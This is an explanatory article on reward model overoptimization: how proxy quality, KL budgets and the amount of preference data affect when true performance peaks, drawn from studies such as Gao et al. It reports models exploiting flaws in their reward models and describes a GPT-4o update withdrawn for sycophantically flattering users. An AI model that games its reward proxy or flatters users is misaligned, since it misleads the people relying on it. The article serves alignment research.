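# Do better proxies make stronger optimization safe? Proxy quality and limits on optimization

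## What are a proxy, its quality and the strength with which it is optimized?

A proxy is a measurable score that stands in for something people want but cannot easily measure. In current AI systems, the proxy is usually a reward model, a neural network that rates another network's outputs. Raising the proxy score tends to help at first, but past some point it often does harm, which researchers call overoptimization. Developers can respond by optimizing the score less strongly or by building a better proxy.

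### From comparisons to a score

Suppose someone wants good short summaries of Reddit posts. Nobody can write down a formula for a good summary, but most people can say which of two they prefer. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) collected about 64,000 such comparisons, mostly from hired labelers, and trained a reward model on them. The reward model takes in a post and a summary and returns a score. Training adjusts the scores so that the difference between the first summary's score and the second's matches the log odds that a labeler prefers the first. A difference of 0 means a 50% chance that the labeler prefers the first, and a difference of 1 means about 73%.

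Suppose a language model writes ten summaries of a new post, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. This is best-of-n sampling, with n = 10. The language model before any selection is the reference policy ("policy" is the usual word in reinforcement learning for whatever produces the outputs). Best-of-n sampling is crude but works rather well. In a post on its mathematics, OpenAI reports that for WebGPT, a question-answering model that browses the web, best-of-64 beat a version trained with reinforcement learning, perhaps in part because the model can visit many more websites in 64 attempts than in one.

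Checking whether the winning summary really is better requires a second score that is treated as the truth. Asking people is expensive, so many experiments use a larger reward model instead and call its output the gold reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) had a gold model with 6 billion parameters label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, then scored the optimized answers with both the proxies and the gold model. The gold model is deliberately larger than the proxies. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), this imitates the real situation, in which human preferences are too complex for a network of finite capacity to capture.

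The imitation is incomplete because Gao and colleagues' experiments leave out the gap between labels and what people want. A labeler may, for example, choose an answer that merely looks right. "Gold" therefore means the truth only for the purposes of one experiment.

Proxy quality is how closely the proxy tracks the gold reward, but its meaning depends on the measure used. Some researchers vary the number of comparisons in the training data, and others vary the size of the reward model. Others report average accuracy, the share of new pairs on which the reward model and the labels agree about the winner. Average accuracy can mislead because best-of-n always selects the output that the proxy ranks highest. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that at n = 64, about half of the selected outputs come from above the proxy's 99th percentile. A reward model could therefore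 rank 99% of outputs correctly and still select badly if its errors are in the 1% it scores highest.

### Measuring how hard the proxy is pushed

Best-of-n leaves the language model unchanged and pays for the selection at every use. Reinforcement learning moves most of the expense into training. The model writes outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (commonly PPO, proximal policy optimization) shifts the model's weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Stiennon and colleagues did not use the bare score for this. From the score of each summary y of a post x they subtracted

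β log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ],

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training writes y, π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the reference policy writes it, and β sets the weight of the penalty. They gave two reasons. The penalty keeps the model from collapsing onto a single way of answering, and it keeps the outputs close to those the reward model saw during its own training. The second reason ties the strength of optimization to the quality of the proxy, since a reward model's record on ordinary summaries is weak evidence about strange ones.

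The logarithm in that penalty, averaged over the model's outputs, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This logarithm is the natural log of the ratio between an output's probability under the optimized model and its probability under the reference policy. If optimization has changed nothing, the KL divergence is zero. Its unit is the nat, and one nat corresponds to a factor of e, about 2.7. For example, if a system keeps only the top 1% of the reference policy's outputs, each of those outputs becomes 100 times more probable, and the KL divergence is log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

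Best-of-n does something close to keeping the top 1/n, so one would guess a divergence of log n. The usual formula is a little lower:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

We can derive the formula by replacing each output with its rank under the proxy, a number u from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Under the reference policy, u is uniform. The highest of n uniform draws has density n·u^(n−1), so the divergence is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) under that density, which equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. The average of log u is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

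| n | KL divergence (nats) | d, the square root of KL | Chance that the winner is in the proxy's top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 10% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | over 99.9% |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | practically 100% |

When n is large, the second term is close to 1, so the divergence is roughly log n − 1 and each additional nat multiplies the number of samples by about 2.7. Going from 5.9 to 6.9 nats takes n from 1,000 to about 2,700, and reaching 20 nats would take 1.3 billion samples per question. OpenAI therefore treats best-of-n as suitable only for small amounts of optimization. It reports that in settings such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples per question to reach 10 nats.

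For years researchers quoted the formula as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model that writes 0 or 1 with equal probability, with a reward that favours 1. Selection can at most return 1 every time, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as more samples are drawn. The formula fails here because outputs repeat, and its derivation assumes that no two draws tie. It is nearly exact when every single output is very improbable, as with most texts of any length, because repeats are then rare, but it can be badly off for multiple-choice answers.

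The formula depends on n and not on the reward model, which makes proxies easy to compare. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) notes that good and bad reward models therefore face the same optimization pressure at a given n. But Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produces far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain or loss in gold reward. Some changes to a model raise the divergence without affecting the proxy or gold score, and a tiny, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal. KL divergence therefore measures optimization strength only within one method, and ten nats of reinforcement learning is a different amount of pressure from ten nats of best-of-n.

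KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, so many plots use its square root, d, on the horizontal axis. In reinforcement learning without a penalty, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d is roughly proportional to the number of steps.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. *Lecture 9* of Lambert's course on training language models traces the popular version to Keith Hoskin in 1996: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Both wordings cover several mechanisms, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four. One of them, causal Goodhart, concerns interventions that break the causal link between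 proxy and goal, and it matters less for reward models than the other three.

In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting the highest score also selects for noise that raises the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a coach who drafts basketball players by height alone and gets players who are better than average but not as good as their height suggested.

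In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches cases unlike those where the link between proxy and goal was observed, and the link fails in these new cases. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length far past the point where it helps.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent that has its own goals, knows the proxy and acts on that knowledge. The standard example, which may be a legend, is that British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

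These mechanisms do not all produce the same curve. Gao and colleagues show that if the gold reward and the noise are independent and normally distributed, the expected gold reward rises by a fixed fraction of any rise in the proxy score. That fraction is the variance of the gold reward divided by the sum of the two variances, so if the variances are equal, the expected gold reward rises half as much as the proxy score. Stronger optimization still increases the expected gold reward in this case. A fall requires noise with a differently shaped distribution or a different mechanism, and Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in their data to extremal Goodhart. They did not expect adversarial effects from the models they tested, and they warned that their trends might break down once models became capable of them.

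An overoptimized model has become better at the proxy, even on new prompts. This distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does worse on new ones. Lambert gives the example of a GPT-4o update that OpenAI shipped in April 2025 and withdrew three days later because the model flattered users and agreed with nearly anything. Part of the training signal came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version did well on offline benchmarks, and users in A/B tests preferred it. Expert testers said it felt off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy that could have quantified their concern.

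### Two strategies

One strategy is to keep the proxy as it is and limit how strongly it is optimized. The simplest limit is early stopping, which means checking the true objective periodically and halting when it stops improving. Another is a bound on n. A KL budget lets the policy raise the proxy score as far as it can without diverging from the reference policy by more than a set amount K. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes such a budget as the consensus recipe against overoptimization. The penalty in the summarization work discourages divergence without setting a maximum. Its ideal solution, which Beirami and colleagues write out, multiplies the reference probability of each output by exp(r/β), where r is the proxy score, and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. A large β keeps the policy close to the reference,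 and as β shrinks, probability concentrates on the highest-scoring outputs. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the penalty had the same effect on gold reward as early stopping.

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a less familiar cap, the quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer takes a base distribution of actions, such as those a person would be likely to take, ranks the actions by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction q. Its expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. With q = 0.01, this is the top-1% rule described above, with an optimization strength of 4.6 nats.

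The other strategy is to improve the objective. In experiments, true performance starts to fall later when the reward model is larger or is trained on more comparisons. Researchers can also use ensembles, which combine the scores of several reward models, or improve the labels. An earlier summarization project had produced outputs that labelers rated highly and researchers rated poorly, so Stiennon and colleagues gave their labelers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept checking their judgments. Labelers ended up agreeing with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with one another (73%). The disagreement among researchers shows that the target is imprecise even when everyone is careful. For outputs that people cannot judge unaided, oversight schemes such as recursive reward modelling use AI systems to help people evaluate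 the work of other AI systems.

Taken to its limit, either improving the proxy or capping optimization seems to make the other unnecessary, so a developer with a fixed budget might reasonably put everything into one of them. If the score measured exactly what people want, the highest-scoring output would be the best one and more search could only help, so no cap would be needed. A tight enough cap, in turn, makes almost any proxy tolerable. At n = 1 the system never uses the reward model, so a terrible one does no damage, and at n = 2 the most harm it can do is pick the worse of two ordinary outputs.

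Real systems fall between these limits, where the inference is shaky. At n = 1, an excellent reward model does no good either. A better proxy is worth building only if someone then optimizes against it, and they still have to decide how much optimization is safe. Economists call two inputs substitutes when having more of one makes additional units of the other less valuable, and complements when it makes them more valuable. The question here is whether progress on the proxy and progress on limiting optimization are substitutes or complements.

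## Does a better reward model move the point where true performance peaks?

In the experiment that established the effect, a better reward model made the gold reward rise for longer and peak higher. Later studies mostly agree that a better reward model raises the peak. There is less evidence about how it changes the peak's location, which a developer needs to know to set a cap on optimization.

### The original experiment

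Gao and colleagues used as their policy a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters that they had fine-tuned on human demonstrations of instruction following. The policy wrote pairs of answers to the same prompt, and they always labeled the answer with the higher gold score as the preferred one. They also tried drawing the labels at random, as if from less consistent labelers, but this only made the results noisier. They trained the proxies on 90,000 comparisons and held back another 10,000 for testing. They dropped two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters because both did little better than guessing.

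They then optimized against the proxies with best-of-n, up to n = 60,000, and with PPO. The PPO runs had no KL penalty, so the policy was not penalized for drifting from the reference. To make the curves comparable, they shifted and rescaled the gold scores so that the unoptimized policy averages zero and one unit is one standard deviation.

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 returned the correct answer, "A sponge", but best-of-100 returned a sentence about a tornado being a swirling cloud of air. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. At 30,000 samples, the selected answer was a pothole, and the gold score rose back to 0.55. Scores on single prompts fluctuate like this, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

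### Where the curve turns

Gao and colleagues found that two simple formulas describe the average gold reward R. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, they are

R = d(a − b·d) for best-of-n,

R = d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and the method. Roughly, a sets how fast the gold reward rises, and b sets how fast offsetting losses build up.

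Gao and colleagues had no theory that predicted these formulas, so they chose them by trying several. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, before running the experiment up to n = 60,000, and it predicted the new results well. This was an easier test than the sample counts suggest, since sixty times as many samples raised d only from 2.4 to 3.2. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes this, but that version extrapolated substantially worse.

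The peak lies where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at

d* = a/(2b), with height a²/(4b).

For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b·log d − b, which is zero when log d = a/b − 1. At that point the bracket in the formula equals b, so the peak is at

d* = exp(a/b − 1), with height b·exp(a/b − 1).

(A caption in the paper gives a/2b as the formula for the maximum gold score under best-of-n. That expression is the location of the peak, and the height is a²/(4b).)

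Under both methods, b fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the reward model's parameter count. Under best-of-n, the value of a also changed with size. Under reinforcement learning it hardly changed, so Gao and colleagues could use one value of a for all proxies, and only b varied with size. They show their fitted values only as points on graphs, so the table below uses invented values, with a = 1 throughout, to show the effect of lowering b.

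| Method | b | Peak at d = | KL at the peak (nats) | Gold reward at the peak | Gold reward back to zero at d = |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 0.4 | 1.25 | 1.6 | 0.63 | 2.5 |
| Best-of-n | 0.3 | 1.67 | 2.8 | 0.83 | 3.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.4 | 4.5 | 20 | 1.8 | 12.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.3 | 10.3 | 106 | 3.1 | 28.0 |

Cutting b by a quarter moves the best-of-n peak from about 12 samples to about 43 and raises its height by a third. Under reinforcement learning, the same cut moves the peak from d = 4.5 to d = 10.3, which is five times the KL divergence, and raises its height from 1.8 to 3.1. The height grows by a smaller factor than d because the height equals b times d at the peak, and b has fallen.

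The two curves also come down differently. At twice the peak's distance, best-of-n has lost everything it gained, whereas reinforcement learning still has 61% of its best gold reward. (The rows for the two methods should not be compared with each other, since the fitted a and b differ between methods.)

In the formula for reinforcement learning, the quality of the proxy makes no difference at d = 1, because the logarithm of 1 is zero and R equals a whatever b is. A larger reward model has an advantage only with further optimization. Gao and colleagues interpret the lower b as better robustness, meaning that larger reward models make fewer mistakes on outputs unlike their training data. A calculation in *Chasing the Tail* (2025) fits this interpretation. It applies a chosen distortion to the gold reward and computes the exact win rate at each KL divergence. When the proxy is inaccurate among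 high-reward outputs, the win rate can look acceptable at small divergences and then collapse as the divergence grows.

This exponential is too steep to extrapolate far. If even larger reward models lowered b to 0.2 and then 0.1, the formula would put the peak at d = 55 and then d = 8,100, with gold rewards of 11 and 810 standard deviations. An answer 810 standard deviations better than average is implausible, so either the trend in b or the formula must break down before that point. The experiment supports a later and higher peak only within the range of reward model sizes it covered.

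### Data, policy size and the KL penalty

Gao and colleagues also varied the amount of preference data, mainly for a proxy of 12 million parameters. More data gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimization, but a and b followed no trend as clean as the one for size. (A 2026 law for preference data describes the height of the peak better.)

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were almost useless. Their average loss on new pairs was close to 0.693, the loss from giving every pair even odds. More training on the same pairs did not help. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.684, compared with 0.686 after one pass, and the gold reward did not change. One pass over 8,000 comparisons lowered the loss to 0.655 and gave substantially better gold rewards. Larger models did not require noticeably less data to pass the threshold. This contradicted other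 findings inside OpenAI, and Gao and colleagues say it may be an artifact of their setup.

Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy and a smaller one reached their peak gold reward at almost the same KL divergence. They had expected the larger policy to peak earlier because it would find the reward model's flaws sooner. They compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, optimizing both first against the 12-million-parameter proxy and then against one with 3 billion. The larger policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization, but the gap between proxy score and gold score was almost the same for both policies.

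Their tentative explanation treats this kind of training as Bayesian updating, with the reference policy as the prior. A larger model would then supply a better prior without optimizing the proxy any harder. Two policy sizes are limited evidence, and *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) still cites the same two sizes for the claim that policy size matters little.

Gao and colleagues also tested the KL penalty, with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. At every penalty weight they tried, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from the reference. A heavier penalty made the run settle earlier on the same curve, so it had the same effect on gold reward as early stopping. At any given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold reward, which widened the gap between them. They caution that this finding may be particularly sensitive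 to the training settings.

PPO itself slows the policy's drift from the reference by keeping each update close to a recent version of the policy. This built-in restraint seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty did, but the reason is unclear.

A penalty of this kind therefore selects a point on the curve but, unlike a better reward model, doesn't change the curve. If that holds generally, even a perfectly tuned penalty can only stop optimization at the peak of true performance, which is low when the proxy is bad.

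### Training without a separate reward model

Many developers now skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons, as in direct preference optimization (DPO). Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with both probabilities measured against the reference policy. The policy also serves as an implicit reward model, whose score for an answer y to a prompt x is β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)].

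Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 human comparisons of Reddit summaries. For each size they tried seven values of β, in effect seven KL budgets. In place of a gold reward, they had GPT-4 judge how often the model's summary beat the dataset's reference summary.

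Under all three methods (DPO, IPO and SLiC), the win rate rose and then fell as the KL budget grew. The smallest model did worst. At the same β, it drifted much further from its reference policy than the larger models, and its win rate started to fall almost at once. The 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimized less, and under IPO it showed little or no decline. Runs with a loose KL budget did best after only a quarter of the training data, then got worse. A smaller check with Gemma 2 2B on a dataset of conversations gave similar curves for DPO and SLiC.

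Unlike many later studies, this one plotted performance against KL divergence, so it gives evidence about where performance peaks. The result agrees with Gao and colleagues, but it does not isolate the effect of the proxy, because in DPO one network is both the policy and the reward model, and a larger network changes both. If policy size has no effect on the peak's location, as the two policies in the earlier experiment suggest, the implicit reward must be responsible for the later peak. But this inference applies a result from PPO and best-of-n to a quite different method, so I would not rely on it heavily.

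Rafailov and colleagues' data confirm that win rates rise and then fall, but they also leave the shape of the curve uncertain. The formula d(a − b·log d) fit the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d, which is the best-of-n formula, did about as well. The choice of formula matters for predicting the peak, which moves in proportion to 1/b under the quadratic in d and exponentially in a/b under the logarithmic formula. *RePO* (2025), which introduces a variant of DPO without a reference policy, also reports a good fit with the logarithmic formula, but there d is the average gap in implicit reward between preferred and rejected answers, so its peak is on a different scale from the others.

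Somewhat surprisingly, these methods overoptimize even though training never uses a reward model to score new outputs. Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to the comparisons, which many different policies can fit equally well. Suppose one labeler prefers answer A to answer B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has rated answer C. If the reference policy writes A and B equally often, a policy that writes each of them half the time fits these labels as well as possible. So does a policy that writes A and B 1% of the time each and C the other 98%. Which policy training produces depends on how the network generalizes. The 1-billion-parameter model generalized more crudely than the larger ones, with answer length explaining much more of its implicit reward.

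### Larger judges and newer models

A reward model can also be a language model that reads two answers and writes down which is better. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained such judges for creative writing, using Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Some gave only a verdict, and others wrote out their reasoning first. The gold model was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, where the story with more votes counted as the better one. It agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs.

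During training, the policy wrote two new stories for each prompt, the smaller judge compared them, and a DPO update followed. Raychev and colleagues saved a set of stories every ten steps and later had the gold model compare them. They turned the results into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess.

Larger judges mostly produced better policies. For a 4-billion-parameter policy, verdict-only judges with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters led to peak ratings of 1,488, 1,549 and 1,719, so using a judge larger than the policy helped. Across all sixteen main runs, doubling the judge's size was associated with a gain of about 145 points for verdict-only judges and 113 for reasoning judges. A policy with a 145-point lead wins about 70% of comparisons. The pattern was less regular among reasoning judges, where the 8-billion-parameter judge (1,507) did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter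 one (1,451).

These results concern the height of the peak. They don't establish its location, because the recordings cover only about 460 steps and the five runs just mentioned reached their best ratings between steps 420 and 460. Some of them might have kept improving. A separate set of runs with a verdict-only judge also suggests that some runs ended too early to show a peak. Reducing β from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the best gold rating from under 400 to 1,122, as one would expect if the runs with larger β had stopped well short of any peak. The KL divergence can't be used to locate the peaks either. Raychev and colleagues could not fully reconstruct the smoothing and other processing applied to the surviving records, and some of the recorded values are negative, which is impossible for a true KL divergence. They decline to derive a safe budget from these records.

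Some runs with reasoning judges did pass a clear peak. In one run, where the policy and the judge each had 4 billion parameters, the judge's rating of the policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while the gold rating fell from 803 to 501. Larger policies also peaked earlier under the same judge. The policies with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters were at their best near the end of the recorded steps, the one with 4 billion around step 320, and the one with 8 billion around step 130.

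The two experiments measure the peak's location on different scales, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that policy size hardly matters. Gao and colleagues located their peaks by KL divergence, while the other experiment counted training steps, which also reflect how fast the policy moves. The reward model affects that speed too. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a more accurate reward model can raise the true reward more slowly than a less accurate one if its scores for the policy's initial outputs vary little. A peak that comes after more steps may therefore reflect only slower training.

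The ratings are also noisy. The rating of the policy trained by an untuned reasoning judge rose from 414 to 542 in ten steps, and each setting has only one run. The early peak at 8 billion parameters is a reason to test more policy sizes, but it is too little evidence to overturn the earlier result.

Aouad and colleagues also used recent models, pairing a 70-billion-parameter gold model with much smaller proxies, but they fitted a law only to the height of the peak.

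### The gold reward is itself a model

In the riddle about holes and water, the gold model scored the right answer, a sponge, at 0.48 and a wrong answer, a pothole, at 0.55, so the wrong answer counted as an improvement in the experiment. Gao and colleagues located every peak using that model's scores, and the peaks might have been elsewhere if people had judged the answers.

Shared mistakes make this worse. Gao and colleagues used the GPT-3 architecture for both their gold model and their proxies, and they warn that reward models may be substantially correlated with one another. When a proxy and the gold model make the same mistake, optimization can exploit it without lowering the gold reward, so the measured peak comes later than the true one. Raychev and colleagues have the same problem because all their models belong to the Qwen3 family. Aouad and colleagues took their gold model and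 their proxies from different families, which should reduce the number of shared mistakes.

The creative-writing experiment shows one thing a gold model can miss. When the verdict-only judge and the policy each had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories at the gold peak began with the same line. A model that compares two stories for one prompt cannot penalize repetition across prompts, but a person reading the whole collection would notice it immediately.

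Raychev and colleagues also asked a different and much larger Qwen3 model to compare the best outputs obtained with verdict-only and reasoning judges in two settings. Based on the gold ratings, the verdict-only outputs should have won about 69% of comparisons in one setting and 82% in the other. The larger model chose them in 42 of 80 comparisons, or 52.5%. With so few comparisons, the true rate could be anywhere from 42% to 63%, still below both predicted rates.

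Rafailov and colleagues come closer to the real situation because they trained their models on human comparisons. But GPT-4 still judged the results, so their peaks show where GPT-4's verdicts were most favorable.

A proxy that matched the gold model perfectly would have b = 0 in these experiments, and the measured gold reward would never fall, however strong the optimization. People reading the outputs could still see quality peak at the point where the gold model's own mistakes began to outweigh what it gets right.

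## How much extra optimization does more preference data buy?

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped, but they could not state a clean rule for how much more optimization it makes safe. Aouad and colleagues propose raising the KL budget K in line with the logarithm of the number of comparisons M, and they predict that the best achievable reward will grow only as the square root of that logarithm. They prove this for a simplified selection problem and then test the reward prediction on language models.

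### A selection problem

The simplified problem has n possible responses, with gold rewards drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p, and the policy has to choose among the relevant ones. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses a similar model to study when a very capable agent with a fixed objective causes disaster.

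An annotator compares M pairs of responses and, in the simplest version, always prefers the one with the higher gold reward. Whoever picks the pairs knows neither the rewards nor the prompt that will come later. The reference policy also uses no information about rewards, so its choices have an average gold reward of μ. The optimized policy can use the results of all M comparisons, and its gain is its average gold reward minus μ.

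For every policy within K nats of the reference policy, Aouad and colleagues prove that

gain ≤ σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

The policy in the proof may use the comparisons in any way, so the bound holds no matter how a developer turns them into a proxy. The KL budget and the data each set an upper limit, and the lower of the two applies.

### The ceiling from the KL budget

K nats can't yield a gain above σ√(2K), even for a policy with perfect knowledge of the rewards. The proof starts from a standard inequality. For any quantity f, the average of f under the optimized policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the reference policy. Let f be t times the amount by which a response's reward exceeds μ, for some positive number t. The reference policy chooses without regard to reward, so under it this excess is normally distributed and the logarithm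 comes to t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

Keeping only the top 1% of outputs, for example, produces a KL divergence of 4.6 nats, at which the largest gain any policy could achieve is 3.03σ. The top 1% of a normal distribution averages 2.67σ above the mean, so this rule achieves 88% of the maximum.

The square root also matches the early part of Gao and colleagues' curves, where the gold reward rises roughly in proportion to d. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) shows that the square-root ceiling depends on how often the reference policy produces extreme rewards. No alignment algorithm can exceed the ceiling if the tails of the reward distribution are no fatter than a normal distribution's, but fatter tails would allow larger gains.

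### The ceiling from the data

M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. Since the rewards are independent, the comparisons carry no information about any other response, so choosing an uncompared response gains nothing on average. The policy can gain only from compared responses that are relevant to the prompt, and there are at most 2pM of these on average. Even with their exact rewards, the policy could do no better than pick the one with the highest reward.

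The best of N normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log N) on average. This bound grows slowly with N because responses far above the mean are rare. A response at least three standard deviations above the mean occurs about once in 740 draws, compared with about once in 32,000 for four standard deviations and once in 3.5 million for five. Replacing N with 2pM, and adding 1 because the number of relevant responses varies, gives a bound of σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

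Suppose M is 300,000 and 1% of responses are relevant to each prompt. Then at most about 6,000 compared responses are relevant, and the data can support a gain of no more than 4.2σ. A policy needs at least 8.7 nats to reach that ceiling, and a larger budget does not raise it. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend a budget K of about log(pM), which is 8 nats here. They argue that a budget would forgo improvement if it grew more slowly than log(pM) and would risk overoptimization if it grew faster.

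### A dataset that approaches the ceiling

An upper bound could be far too optimistic, so Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset that comes fairly close to it. They compare every pair among about √(2M) responses, which takes at most M comparisons and reveals the full ranking of those responses. With 300,000 comparisons, they can rank 774 responses.

When a prompt arrives, the policy takes the ranked responses that are relevant, draws e^K of them at random (or takes them all if there are fewer) and returns the highest-ranked one. Choosing the best of s responses instead of a random one costs at most log s nats, so the policy stays within its budget. When both the budget and the data are large, its gain is close to

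σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(p√(2M)) } ).

Since log √M is half of log M, this gain is smaller than the ceiling by a factor of at most about √2 as M grows, which is why Aouad and colleagues call the bounds tight. The gap can be wider at realistic dataset sizes if p is small. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1%, the data term is 8.7 nats in the upper bound and 2.0 nats in the construction, and the two formulas differ by a factor of about two.

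The same ceiling holds when the annotator makes mistakes. In the noisy version, the annotator is more likely to prefer the better response when the difference in reward is larger, as in standard reward-model training. The policy then ranks each response by the share of comparisons it won, and the loss from ranking errors shrinks to zero as the dataset grows. But if the noise is on the same scale as σ, the proof's bound on the loss doesn't fall below one standard deviation until the set contains about 10^35 responses. The actual loss is probably far smaller, but the theorem guarantees very little for noisy datasets of practical size.

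### From comparisons to samples

In best-of-n, the KL divergence is roughly log n − 1. If the budget grows as log M, as the upper bound allows, n can grow in proportion to M. If it grows as half of log M, as in the construction, n can grow only in proportion to √M. The table shows both cases relative to a dataset of 600 comparisons.

| Comparisons M | Increase in usable n | Extra KL budget (nats) | Increase in √(log M) |
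|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 3.2 to 10 times | 1.2 to 2.3 | 1.17 times |
| 60,000 | 10 to 100 times | 2.3 to 4.6 | 1.31 times |
| 300,000 | 22 to 500 times | 3.1 to 6.2 | 1.40 times |
| 300 million | 710 to 500,000 times | 6.6 to 13.1 | 1.75 times |

More data therefore allows many more samples but only a little more reward. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies √(log M) by only 1.4. Doubling √(log M) would require raising M to the fourth power, from 600 comparisons to about 130 billion.

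A developer who has already found a good budget for one dataset could add between 1.2 and 2.3 nats for each tenfold increase in comparisons. Developers can't calculate that initial budget from the formula K = log(pM), because nobody knows p for a real set of prompts. The range applies only to best-of-n, since reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence for the same gain.

### The test on language models

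Aouad and colleagues took 1,000 user prompts from LMArena, a website for comparing chatbots. For each prompt, they sampled 600 responses from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and formed 300 pairs. A 70-billion-parameter reward model based on Llama 3.3 served as the gold model and labeled all 300,000 pairs. The proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

The experiment varied M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset, with 600 comparisons, covers only two prompts. The results therefore measure the benefit of more comparisons on new prompts, and additional comparisons on the same prompts might help less.

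For the evaluation, they used 128 other prompts with 8,192 responses each. They ran best-of-n at values of n up to 8,192 and recorded the highest average gold reward for each proxy. Then they fitted a + b·f(M) to these peaks with four choices of f. For the smallest proxy without label noise, the predicted √(log M) had an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.990 for log M, 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. The predicted form also fitted well for the larger proxies, with an R² of 0.989 at 1.7 billion parameters and 0.972 at 4 billion.

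These results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They distinguish √(log M) from log M much less well, because over this range one is almost a linear function of the other. Curves of the two forms with the same endpoints differ by at most about 4% of the total rise. A paired test favored √(log M) for the two larger proxies without noise but found no significant difference for the smallest.

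The comparison was even harder with noisy data, in which 33.6% of the labels contradicted the gold model's ranking. Log M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy (0.954 against 0.951), and √(log M) for the 1.7-billion-parameter proxy (0.963 against 0.957). The choice between them affects extrapolation. For another thousandfold increase, to 300 million comparisons, √(log M) predicts a further gain equal to 85% of the gain between 600 and 300,000, while log M predicts 111%.

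The fitted formula also has a free constant a that is not in the theorem, so 1.4 is the growth in √(log M), and the measured reward may have grown by a different factor.

The pattern also held when Aouad and colleagues replaced best-of-n with exponential tilting. This method reweights the 8,192 responses to approximate the ideal solution under a KL penalty, without training the policy. They leave policy training and human preferences for future work.

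### Does the theory explain the fit?

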